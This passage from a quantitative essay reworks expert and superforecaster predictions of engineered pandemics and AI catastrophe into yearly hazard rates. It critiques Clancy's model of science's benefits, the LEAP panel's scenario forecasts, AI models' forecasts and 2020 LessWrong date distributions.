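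He also calls this weak evidence, because only 14 biosecurity experts took part and most of the changes are much smaller than the spread of views within each group. About a tenth of the superforecasters put the chance of an engineered pandemic by 2100 at practically nothing, and another tenth at 10% or more. At least two of the experts put it above 25%. Williams writes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that eight of the 14 experts were graduate students and that the group doesn't represent the field.

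The rise in the superforecasters' hazard is also fragile because it depends on their 2030 forecast. Counting eight years to 2030, their hazard for engineered pandemics doubles after that date, from 0.031% to 0.063% a year. If they had forecast 0.43% by 2030 instead of 0.25%, their hazard would have been constant at 0.054% a year until 2050. Continuing that hazard to 2100 gives 4.1%, close to the 4% they forecast. Their forecasts therefore fit a constant yearly risk, except for a low answer for 2030. The natural disaster forecasts had the same flaw, and their implied hazard also doubled.

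The experts' forecasts are harder to fit to a constant yearly risk. A constant risk from 2031 to 2100 would imply a forecast of 3.9% by 2050, about half of the 8% they gave. If the yearly risk of 2031–2050 had continued, the forecast for 2100 would be 23%, but they gave 10.25%. Their forecasts imply that yearly risk peaks in 2031–2050 and then falls sevenfold, and a twofold margin of error doesn't remove this peak.

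Natural pandemics provide a partial control, since nobody expects a breakthrough in genetic engineering to change how often animal viruses cross into people. Yet the experts' hazard for natural pandemics also rises by about 60% after 2030 and falls by two thirds after 2050. The teams mentioned that climate change, travel and new patterns of land use might raise the risk, and that vaccines and disease surveillance might lower it. Williams reports that they usually started from a historical rate of about 0.3% a year, which would give 20% to 24% by 2100, and then adjusted downwards for modern medicine. None of this explains the peak between 2031 and 2050. Whatever produced it may also account for some of the peak in the experts' forecasts for engineered pandemics.

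Dividing the hazard of an engineered pandemic by that of a natural one removes the part they share. For the experts, this ratio is 1.2 before 2030, 1.7 from 2031 to 2050, and 0.7 afterwards. For the superforecasters, it rises from 0.5 to 1.0 to 1.3 over the same periods. Both groups expected engineered pandemics to become more likely relative to natural ones by mid-century, but they disagreed about the period after 2050.

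The experts' 8% by 2050 is hard to reconcile with their other answers. Their median forecast for the number of bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for governments and for other groups. The mismatch might be because a pathogen that kills 80 million could also escape from a laboratory, or because the median can be zero even if a minority of experts is worried about attacks. Williams suggests that one or both groups of forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes to disaster, or that the experts were thinking of a route the questions left out, such as release by an AI.

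### Worlds in which the question is moot

A forecaster may give a low probability for a pandemic by 2100 because she thinks viruses will be hard to engineer, or because she expects AI to have transformed the world or killed everyone by then. Clancy's model concerns the risk in a world that still resembles ours, so he tries to remove the effect of those AI expectations from the forecasts.

He first subtracts the risk from engineered pathogens from the forecasts of extinction from any cause by 2100, which leaves about 0.9% for the superforecasters and 5.1% for the experts. He then adds the chance that AI transforms the economy, using forecasts that world output will grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. The superforecasters gave this 2.75% and the AI experts 25%. He spreads the sums, 3.65% and 30.1%, evenly over the century to get yearly chances of 0.05% and 0.46% that the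 present order ends.

He then assumes that no engineered pandemic can happen in a world that has been through either change, which gives

P(pandemic, if the present order lasts) = P(pandemic) / P(the present order lasts)

For the experts, the chance that the present order lasts is about 97% to 2030, 88% to 2050 and 70% to 2100. Dividing by these chances raises their forecasts from 1.22% to 1.26% for 2030, from 8% to 9.06% for 2050, and from 10.25% to 14.62% for 2100. The 2100 forecast rises most because its divisor is smallest. The probability added between 2050 and 2100 grows from 2.25 to 5.56 points, so the yearly risk in that period rises from 0.05% to 0.13%, while the yearly risk for 2030 to 2050 rises from 0.35% to 0.41%. The superforecasters' yearly rates stay the same to two decimal places.

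The purpose is sound, but the division overcorrects. Of every 100 worlds, about 18 leave the present order between 2050 and 2100. Clancy gives these worlds the same 9% chance of a pandemic by 2050 as any other when he adjusts the 2050 forecast, but treats them as having had no pandemic at all when he adjusts the 2100 forecast, even if AI transformed them only in 2095. The difference between the two adjusted figures isn't a hazard, because they describe different sets of worlds.

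A consistent method removes each world from the count in the year it changes and assumes it faces the ordinary risk until then. With the same 30.1%, the experts' yearly risk is about 0.39% from 2031 to 2050 and 0.064% after that. Under this method, the correction raises the later rate only from 0.05% to 0.064%, and the yearly risk falls sixfold after 2050, compared with threefold in Clancy's figures.

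The size of the correction also depends on people who aren't biosecurity experts, since most of the 30.1% comes from the AI specialists. Clancy acknowledges that he is mixing groups. If the biosecurity experts expected explosive growth as rarely as the superforecasters did, the correction would nearly vanish. A year of 15% growth also might not make engineered viruses impossible, since the same AI could help to design them.

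### The step and its free parameter

Clancy next assumes a shape. The yearly risk of an engineered pandemic is q₀ from 2023 until some onset year t₁, and q₁ afterwards. The baseline q₀ comes from the forecast for 2030. The onset year must fall after 2030 and before 2050, and for any choice of it the forecast for 2050 fixes the higher rate:

q₁ = 1 − [(1 − F(2050)) / (1 − q₀)^(t₁ − 2023)]^(1/(2050 − t₁))

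Here F(2050) is the adjusted probability by 2050. The formula takes the total risk to 2050, removes the baseline years' share, and spreads the rest over the remaining years.

The onset year has to be assumed, because two forecasts can't determine three numbers. The table applies the formula to Clancy's adjusted forecasts, using his count of years, and shows the probability by 2100 if the higher rate continues.

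| Onset year | Superforecasters, rate after onset | Implied by 2100 | Experts, rate after onset | Implied by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.06% | 4.6% | 0.41% | 26% |
| 2035 | 0.07% | 5.1% | 0.49% | 29% |
| 2038 | 0.08% | 5.5% | 0.56% | 31% |
| 2040 | 0.09% | 6.0% | 0.64% | 34% |
| 2045 | 0.15% | 8.6% | 1.1% | 48% |
| 2049 | 0.60% | 27% | 4.7% | 92% |
| *Adjusted forecast* | | *4.16%* | | *14.62%* |

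Every row reproduces the forecasts for 2030 and 2050 exactly, so Clancy chooses the onset year by judgement. He wants to err towards a higher rate, which makes science look worse, but he also wants a rate that changes little when the onset year moves and doesn't make the risk swing wildly. He settles on 2038 and 0.08% for the superforecasters, against a baseline of 0.04%, and on 2037 for the experts, against a baseline of 0.18%. The higher rate stays within 25% of his choice for any onset from 2030 to 2041 for the superforecasters, and from 2030 to 2040 for the experts.

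The experts' rate after the onset is 0.53% in his text and 0.58% in his summary table. The formula gives 0.53% for an onset in 2037, while 0.58% would fit an onset between 2038 and 2039. He uses 0.58% in his later calculations. The error has little effect on his final estimate of the experts' extra mortality, which would be about a twentieth lower with 0.53%.

The forecasts for 2100 are a larger problem. If the experts had believed in a lasting step, they should have given at least 26% by 2100, but their adjusted figure is 14.62%, and no onset year removes the gap. The superforecasters come closer, with an implied 4.6% against an adjusted forecast of 4.16%, but only if the onset is in 2030, where the step is smallest. Clancy acknowledges that the rate he derives for 2050 to 2100 is lower than the rate after his step, and says that leaving it out can be justified as a decision to ignore the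 forecasts for that period. He adds that keeping the higher rate makes the benefits of science look smaller, so the choice works against his own conclusion.

The forecasts therefore imply a rise in yearly risk between the 2020s and the middle of the century, though the superforecasters' rise is so small that it could be an accident of one answer. Clancy adds the date of the rise and the assumptions that it is abrupt and that it lasts. A gradual climb from 2031 to 2050 would fit the same two numbers just as well.

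### The pessimists' path

To see how far the results depend on medians, Clancy also read off forecasts near the 90th percentile of the experts, which were 5% by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 25% by 2100. After his correction, the yearly risk is about 0.75% until 2030, 0.34% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.64% after that. This risk falls and then rises, whereas the risk from the experts' median forecasts rises and then falls. He concludes that a time of perils beginning later doesn't describe the views of these more worried experts, and he thinks their views fit better with one that has already begun.

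The yearly rate falls and then rises largely because of one round number, the 5% forecast for 2030. A constant yearly rate that gives a 10% cumulative risk by 2050 would give 3% by 2030 and 25.4% by 2100, almost exactly the 25% in the set. If the 2030 forecast had been 3%, the uncorrected rate would have stayed level at about 0.38% a year for the whole century. Clancy's division makes the later rise steeper by raising the rate after 2050 from 0.36% to 0.64%.

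He also read the three figures from separate charts, one for each date, so they may not come from the same people. With 14 experts, the 90th percentile depends on one or two people. He suggests that the pessimists think the danger is already here, and a steady, high hazard supports this better than one that falls and then rises.

### From pandemics to deaths

To get from the yearly risk of a pandemic to the yearly risk of dying in one, Clancy uses forecasts of worse events by 2100. The organisers collected these in surveys outside the main tournament because they feared that written discussion might spread dangerous ideas. The superforecasters gave a 0.85% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 10% of humanity, and a 0.01% chance that one would cause extinction. The experts gave 4% and 1%.

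Williams gives slightly lower figures for the first event, 0.8% and 3%, and reports that only seven biosecurity experts answered the survey after the tournament. Much of what follows depends on the experts' 1% for extinction, which is the median of those seven answers.

Clancy assumes that pandemics killing between 1% and 10% of people kill 2% on average, and that worse ones short of extinction kill 20%. He also assumes that nobody can yet engineer a virus able to cause extinction, and that this becomes possible only at the onset, in 2037 or 2038. All of the forecast extinction risk then falls after that date, which gives 0.00016% a year for the superforecasters and 0.023% for the experts, a difference of more than a hundredfold. On these figures, superforecasters expect one engineered pandemic in 500 to end in extinction, and experts expect one in 26.

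Adding up the death tolls gives each person's yearly risk of dying in an engineered pandemic. The superforecasters' figure doubles at the onset, from 0.002% to 0.0041%, and the experts' rises sixfold, from 0.0075% to 0.046%. Clancy compares the increases with Covid-19, which killed about 0.1% of humanity in 2021. The superforecasters' increase is like repeating that year's Covid-19 deaths every 48 years, and the experts' is like repeating them every two and a half years.

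About three fifths of the experts' increase comes from extinction, and Clancy's extinction figures are for 2100 alone, so they don't show how the risk changes over time. He assumes that extinction risk starts only at the onset. If the experts thought that a virus able to kill everyone was already possible, the same 1% would be spread over the whole period from 2023, and the yearly extinction risk would be about a fifth lower and would not jump at the onset. Clancy describes his assumption as conservative because it makes delaying the onset more valuable, and for his purpose it is, but the forecasts don't show extinction risk rising at the onset.

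### Whether faster science is worth it

In Clancy's model, only the increase in risk at the onset counts against science, because a pause can postpone that increase but can't affect existing risks. Setting extinction aside, he finds that science is worth its dangers as long as it adds less than about 0.13% a year to everyone's risk of dying, or 0.15% in a simpler version of the model. The superforecasters' increase is about a sixtieth of the 0.13% limit, and the experts' is a little under a third of it.

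He measures value against giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In the version he prefers, a dollar spent on science does 69 times as much good if there are no new dangers, 68 times as much with the superforecasters' figures, and 48 times as much with the experts'. The date the danger starts also makes little difference. In the simpler model, the experts' figures give a multiple of 239 if it starts in 15 years and 227 if it starts next year. Uncertainty about the step matters little here, because even a large error would leave the experts' increase below the limit.

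Extinction changes the answer because it destroys the whole future. The expected loss from one extra year in the dangerous period is roughly the yearly extinction risk multiplied by the value of everything that would come after the present order ends. With the experts' risk, faster science stops being worthwhile if that future is worth more than about 95 years of the world's present wellbeing, or 470 in the simpler model. With the superforecasters' risk, the limit is 19,000 to 91,000 years. Many people would put the future's value between these two ranges, so their answer depends on which forecasters they use.

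Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimates. One of his reasons is that the participants who did best on reciprocal scoring gave lower risks, though the scoring method may explain that. Another is that participants who were pessimistic about one risk tended to be pessimistic about unrelated ones. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance of a natural catastrophe by 2100 at 0.14%, and the least worried third put it at 0.01%. Views about AI shouldn't affect anyone's estimate of the risk from asteroids, so he suspects that pessimistic people are drawn to the study of catastrophe.

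His remaining reason is a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, in which specialists forecast biological attacks by various groups from 2013 to 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks and their lowest to 1.23, and apparently one took place. This is a single example, and the case for the superforecasters has weakened since he wrote, because the Forecasting Research Institute has found the two groups about equally accurate on the resolved questions.

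He gives the experts a one in four chance of being right about the danger. If they are, he gives an even chance that the relevant discoveries haven't been made yet, so a pause could still delay the onset, and an even chance that faster science couldn't also end the danger sooner. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He doesn't take the calculation further, because he distrusts models that reach so far beyond experience. But 6% of the experts' extinction risk is still about nine times the superforecasters' figure. At that level of risk, faster science would do more harm than good if the future were worth more than about 2,000 years of present wellbeing, before allowing for the chance that it reduces the danger. For anyone who values a long future, the conclusion therefore depends mostly on the small chance that the experts are right.

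An extra year of scientific progress adds a year of danger if the risk jumps and stays high, but if the risk later falls because people develop defences, science brings forward the end of the danger as well as its start. Clancy takes this second possibility seriously. Research can move quickly towards new threats, as it did in the Covid-19 pandemic, when about 5% of new scientific papers concerned the disease. The experts' forecasts also fall steeply after 2050, even after his correction. He says that faster science would then shorten the dangerous period. This is true of a lasting increase in the pace of research, but a single extra year of progress would only move the whole period a year earlier. In either case, most of the harm that his step model attributes to science disappears. The 2100 forecasts that he set aside when fitting the step support this view.

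### An onset that may already have passed

A later survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, bears on the onset year. Researchers asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The median specialist put the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if the models gained several abilities, including matching a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The median respondent expected models to match the team after 2030, but the researchers then ran the test and found that existing models had already done so.

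The survey describes a step in yearly risk, with one rate before an event and another after it. Taken at face value, it implies that the step came years before the specialists expected. But they were judging an imagined future, and someone who learns that models pass the test today may decide that the test was a poor sign of danger. The survey also covers much smaller epidemics than the tournament does, so the rates don't measure the same thing. Still, the comparison raises a doubt about the tournament's experts, who put the risk of an engineered pathogen killing 80 million people at 0.35% a year between 2030 and 2050. That is higher than the specialists' baseline for epidemics of any human origin that kill 100,000.

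If AI caused the step, a pause in academic biology would not have delayed it. Clancy calls this being "too late". He notes that AI companies work mostly outside the universities his science policies would affect, and that the published literature may already contain the knowledge an attacker needs. In that case science brings only benefits, and its value in his simpler model, using the experts' figures, rises from 239 to 305 times that of the cash gift.

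The specialists thought safeguards could bring a higher rate back down. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median specialist expected a risk of 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders.

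## AI catastrophe forecasts from the 2026 expert panel

The tournament's AI forecasts date from before ChatGPT, and only 30 AI specialists answered the catastrophe question. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a larger and longer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends the same people new questions about AI roughly every month. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI industry workers, and policy think tank researchers. About 60 superforecasters and more than a thousand members of the American public also take part.

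According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered that round, including 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers. The catastrophe questions were in the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the panel's ninth wave. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, using the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause.

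The institute asked the panelists to imagine two versions of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Neither scenario covers the years after 2030, so a forecaster could imagine slow progress in the 2020s followed by fast progress in the 2030s.

Panelists also gave forecasts without assuming a scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' medians, and Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, gives the superforecasters' medians. The yearly rates below count from mid-2026, so the first period lasts four and a half years.

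| Group and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per year, mid-2026 to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 0.067% | 0.086% | 0.062% |
| Superforecasters, no scenario | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% | 0.022% | 0.039% | 0.031% |

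In the slow scenario, the yearly risk rises after 2030 to more than two and a half times its earlier level, then falls by more than half after 2050. The rise depends on a very small forecast for 2030. If that forecast were 0.18% instead of 0.08%, the yearly risk would stay constant until 2050. Still, the rise and fall make sense if panelists thought that slow progress in the 2020s would postpone the dangerous period to the 2030s and 2040s.

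In the rapid scenario, the yearly risk is almost level until 2050 and then halves. The small decline after 2030 disappears if we count from the start of 2026 instead of the middle. But the risk probably varies over the four and a half years before the end of 2030, because the scenario describes AI at the end of that period and the systems of 2027 may be much weaker. If the yearly risk climbed steadily from zero, it would reach about 0.45% by the end of 2030, twice the average for the period, and would have to fall soon afterwards to fit the forecast for 2050.

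The institute says that moving from slow to rapid progress multiplies the risk of catastrophe by about five. This holds for the 2050 and 2100 forecasts, but the ratio for 2030 is 12.5. The yearly risk after 2050 is also about five times as high in the rapid scenario, which is surprising if AI risk comes from a single transition. If slow progress only delayed the transition, more of the slow scenario's risk would fall late in the century, and its total by 2100 would begin to catch up with the rapid scenario's.

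One explanation is that panelists thought a fast transition would be more dangerous than a slow one. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress raises the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt. Another explanation is that many panelists expected no transition by 2100 in the slow scenario. The medians fit both explanations and a third, that powerful AI remains dangerous for as long as it exists.

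The panelists' forecasts imply about the same risk from causes other than AI whether AI progress is rapid or slow. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, which leaves 5% for other causes. The institute also calculated AI's share of each expert's total risk, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. With slow progress, a 2% AI risk that makes up 30% of the total implies a total of nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. The forecasts with no scenario also leave 5%, since the experts gave 10% for any cause and 5% for AI.

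### Weighting the scenarios

A person who is unsure which scenario will come true should average the cumulative probabilities, weighting each by the chance of its scenario. If w is the chance of rapid progress and there are only two possibilities,

F(t) = w × F_rapid(t) + (1 − w) × F_slow(t)

The hazards then follow from F(t) in the usual way. Averaging the hazards directly with fixed weights is slightly wrong, because catastrophe is more common in the rapid worlds, so they make up a smaller share of the worlds that survive. The error is tiny at these low probabilities. The weights in this table are illustrative.

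| Weight on rapid progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per year, mid-2026 to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 0.038% | 0.062% | 0.029% |
| 25% | 0.31% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0.069% | 0.085% | 0.041% |
| 50% | 0.54% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 0.12% | 0.13% | 0.063% |
| 75% | 0.77% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.085% |

When rapid progress has a low weight, the combined yearly risk rises and then falls, as in the slow scenario. The peak becomes less pronounced as the weight increases, and above a weight of about 60% the yearly risk is highest at the start. The yearly risk halves after 2050 at any weight because it halves in both scenarios.

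The experts' forecasts with no scenario assumed match a weight of 24% for 2030, 25% for 2050 and 38% for 2100. The 2100 weight is higher because the experts gave a 5% chance of catastrophe, while a weight of 25% would produce 4%. Their forecasts are also very close to a constant yearly risk of 0.069%, which would make the chance of catastrophe 0.3% by 2030, 1.7% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The experts gave 0.3%, 2% and 5%. The superforecasters' yearly risk rises by about three quarters after 2030 and then falls by a fifth. Both changes are within the twofold margin suggested by the natural disaster forecasts.

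A level path like this may not describe any world the panelists had in mind. They expected a yearly risk of about 0.2% for the next quarter century if AI progresses rapidly, and one that starts about a twelfth as high otherwise. The average of the two happens to be flat. By 2031 forecasters will know how far AI has come and can use whichever path applies instead of the average. The absence of a catastrophe would be almost no help in choosing between them. Someone who starts with a weight of 25% on rapid progress and sees no catastrophe by the end of 2030 should lower it only to 24.8%, since even with rapid progress there was a 99% chance of avoiding one until then.

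In the first wave, in summer 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. On average, experts expected 28% to choose slow and 23% to choose rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. These shares are predicted votes, so they can't be used directly as probability weights for the three scenarios. A forecaster could be certain that moderate progress will win the vote and still expect 23% of the panel to choose rapid. The institute's first report called the shares probabilities, but the institute changed the wording after readers objected.

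If we treat the shares as probabilities anyway, the moderate scenario's risk must be about 0.1% by 2030, 1.2% by 2050 and 4.4% by 2100 for the weighted average of the three scenarios to match the experts' overall forecasts. The moderate scenario would then be barely riskier than the slow one until 2050 but more than twice as risky by 2100. Some panelists may have believed this, but the calculation mixes medians from 2026 with average vote shares from 2025. An overall forecast has to equal the weighted average of the scenario forecasts exactly only for one person's probabilities or for a group's means.

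Recent evidence gives some reason to put more weight on rapid progress than the panel did in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave's forecasts of the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, about double the figure when the survey opened three weeks earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that experts had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most.

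These results concern the speed of AI progress, and underestimating it doesn't by itself show that the risk forecasts within each scenario are too low. Increasing the weight on rapid progress from 25% to 50% would raise the forecast for 2100 from 4% to 6%.

### Asking AI models

In September 2026 the institute began publishing forecasts from four AI models. On 10 September, the median forecast was a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These figures imply a yearly risk of 0.11% from that day until 2030, 0.29% from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14% afterwards. This rise and fall is clearer than in the experts' overall forecasts, and the models' figures for 2050 and 2100 are slightly above the experts' figures for rapid progress.

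The models also gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months. Their forecasts therefore imply that the yearly risk rises about fourteenfold in September 2027, to 0.14% a year for the rest of the period to 2030. Fast AI progress might explain some of that rise. But the models also gave a 0.04% chance of a catastrophe from any cause within 12 months and a 1.1% chance by 2030. Subtracting the AI figures shows that the yearly risk from all other causes rises about sixfold on the same date, and there is no reason for nuclear war and pandemics to become six times as likely in the autumn of 2027. The models probably give very low numbers for short periods, as the tournament's forecasters seem to have done for 2030.

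The individual models' forecasts for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The models have probably learned from many of the human forecasts, so they are not an independent check on them.

### A smaller disaster and its date

LEAP panelists also estimated the chance of a much less severe event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage. The median estimate that this would happen by the end of 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. Panelists most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

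Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happens, will happen by 2031, and a 50% chance that it will happen by 2035. The experts gave a 62% chance that one happens at all, which implies a 15.5% chance of a catastrophe by 2031 (62% × 25%) and a 31% chance by 2035 (62% × 50%).

| Group | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2050 | Hazard per year, mid-2026 to 2031 | 2032–2035 | 2036–2050 |
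|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 15.5% | 31% | 62% | 3.1% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Superforecasters | 17.5% | 35% | 70% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 5.2% |

These probabilities are high enough that subtracting them gives a badly misleading yearly risk. By subtraction, the experts' yearly risk falls by almost half after 2035, from 3.9 percentage points a year to 2.1, but the hazard falls by only a fifth.

Multiplying the medians can give a result far from the median of the forecasters' individual products. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of the event by 2050 at 30%, 62% and 95%, and their chances of it happening by 2035, if it happens by 2050, are 20%, 50% and 80% in some order. The product of the medians is always 31%. The median of the three products is also 31% if the forecasters at 30%, 62% and 95% give 20%, 50% and 80%, in that order. But it is 15% if they give 50%, 20% and 80%, and 47.5%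 if they give 20%, 80% and 50%.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in the panel's early forecasts, so the panelists disagree enough for this to matter. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median. A smaller uncertainty is which dates panelists had in mind for the condition. If some pictured an event at any date, including after 2050, the figures of 15.5% and 31% are too low.

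Up to 2050, the experts' cumulative hazard for this event is almost fifty times their cumulative hazard for an AI catastrophe, so they expected most AI disasters to stop far short of killing a tenth of humanity. Some thought early disasters would act as warnings and lead governments to impose protections. If that is right, a serious accident in the early 2030s would lower the yearly risk of catastrophe afterwards, which might partly explain why that risk falls after 2050 in both scenarios.

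### Carrying the 2022 forecasts forward

To compare the tournament's AI forecasts with LEAP's, we have to allow for the three and a half years that have passed without a catastrophe. If s is the new starting date, the updated probability is

F′(t) = [F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)]

This subtracts the risk for the years already survived and divides by the chance of surviving them. The tournament didn't ask about 2026, but assuming a constant hazard from 2023 to 2030 gives F(s) = 0.15%.

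| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament AI experts, as given in 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| The same, carried to mid-2026 | 0.20% | 4.9% | 11.9% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Tournament superforecasters, as given in 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same, carried to mid-2026 | 0.006% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026, no scenario | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

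Surviving to mid-2026 barely changes the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, because the 2022 forecasts already implied a 99.85% chance of it. Only the 2030 forecast changes much, and the size of the change depends on how the 2022 experts expected the risk to be spread over the eight years. If they expected it to grow steadily from zero, more of it would fall after mid-2026, and the updated figure would be 0.28%. However the risk was spread, the figure cannot exceed 0.35%.

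The experts' updated forecast of 0.2% by 2030 is between LEAP's slow scenario (0.08%) and its rapid one (1%), and close to LEAP's forecast with no scenario assumed. But the old path reaches 4.9% by 2050, the same as LEAP's rapid scenario, and 11.9% by 2100, higher than any of the LEAP medians for AI. The 2026 experts therefore look more optimistic about the long run than the 2022 experts, even though AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected.

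The superforecasters raised mainly their near-term forecasts. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at about eighteen times the updated 2022 figure, while their forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are only 21% and 13% higher. The tournament forecasts implied that yearly risk would rise 29-fold after 2030, but the new ones imply a rise of less than twofold. The superforecasters may now expect dangerous AI sooner. They may also have avoided writing down a number as small as 0.01% this time.

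The LEAP experts' apparent optimism probably comes largely from who took part. The tournament probably attracted experts who were already worried, while LEAP draws on a much wider range of professions. LEAP's experts are less worried about catastrophe in general, and put the chance of one from any cause by 2100 at 10%, half of what the tournament's experts gave. The tournament was also a months-long debate, while LEAP is a survey.

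Panelists can also interpret the questions differently. They have to decide whether AI "directly caused" a nuclear war that began with a faulty warning system, or an epidemic that began when a chatbot helped someone make a virus. Some wrote that AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated the older dangers as separate. If the 2022 forecasters counted different catastrophes as caused by AI, their numbers would differ from the panel's even if both groups agreed about the future.

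A survey can show that opinion has changed only if the same people answer the same question twice. LEAP asked about the overall impact of AI by 2040, using a ten-level scale whose top level is the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both the first and eighth waves, the average expected level rose over nine months by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Superforecasters also seem to have changed their forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 more than experts did. But the scale measures how much AI changes the world, for better or worse, and in the same wave 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

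## Forecasts given as a spread of dates

Probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100 give only an average risk between those dates. A few people have instead spread their probability over the whole coming century, so their forecasts give a risk for each year.

### Eight forecasts from 2020

In 2020 the research organisation Ought asked users of LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, to forecast the date of an existential catastrophe. Each participant used Ought's forecasting tool, Elicit, to assign probabilities to intervals of years before 2120. Any probability left over stood for a later catastrophe or none at all. The average of the eight forecasts Ought had by 26 September gave a 19.3% chance of catastrophe before 2120, and the most dangerous year was 2040.

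The total is close to Ord's one in six for the same period. Spread evenly, it would be about 0.21% a year, but the participants expected the risk to peak within twenty years.

The individual forecasts had very different shapes. One participant lowered Ord's one in six slightly, then gave a little more weight to the years in which people expected AGI, so the yearly risk is nearly constant, with a small rise around those years. Another took a distribution for the arrival of AGI, added an uncertain but probably short delay before superintelligence, and multiplied by the chance that this goes badly. That chance averaged about 50% and fell over time, because people who get AGI later will have had longer to work out how to handle it. In this forecast, the yearly risk rises and falls steeply, with very little risk outside the peak.

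A third participant built a forecast from questions on Metaculus, whose users had put the chance that a catastrophe kills more than 95% of humanity by 2100 at 9.2%, mostly because of AI. The participant lowered this to 6% for extinction by AI, 1% for nuclear war and 0.4% for biological risks. The participant took the AI dates from Metaculus forecasts of when an AI catastrophe would occur and the nuclear dates from forecasts of a war between great powers, and gave the biological risk a deliberately uninformative spread of dates. The final forecast is the sum of these three curves, and AI makes up about four fifths of the total.

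On a separate Metaculus question about existential risk, users gave only a 2% chance by 2100. The participant couldn't reconcile this with the 7% chance that AI kills more than 95% of people, and used the higher figure. Starting from 2% would have cut the total by almost three quarters. A full curve can therefore be based on forecasts that conflict.

Participants often judged the size of the risk separately from its timing. When another user questioned one participant's 50% chance of AI going badly, the participant conceded that 40% might have been better. That change would lower the whole curve by a fifth without moving its peak. The timing is harder to defend, and one participant, noticing that their forecast made a catastrophe in the 2030s seven times as likely as one in the 2090s, doubted that they had strong enough evidence for that ratio.

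The participants were a handful of volunteers who could see each other's forecasts, and the thread opened with Aird's as an example, so the 19.3% is weak evidence of expert opinion.

### Asking for a probability or asking for a year

Forecasters can give a spread of dates without drawing it, by answering either of two kinds of question. A fixed-year question asks for the probability that the event will have happened by a given year. A fixed-probability question asks for the year by which that probability reaches a given level, such as 50%. A person with one settled view should give answers to both that fit the same curve.

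AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has tested this in its surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. The survey asked when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers randomly assigned each person to name either years or probabilities throughout the survey. Those who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away.

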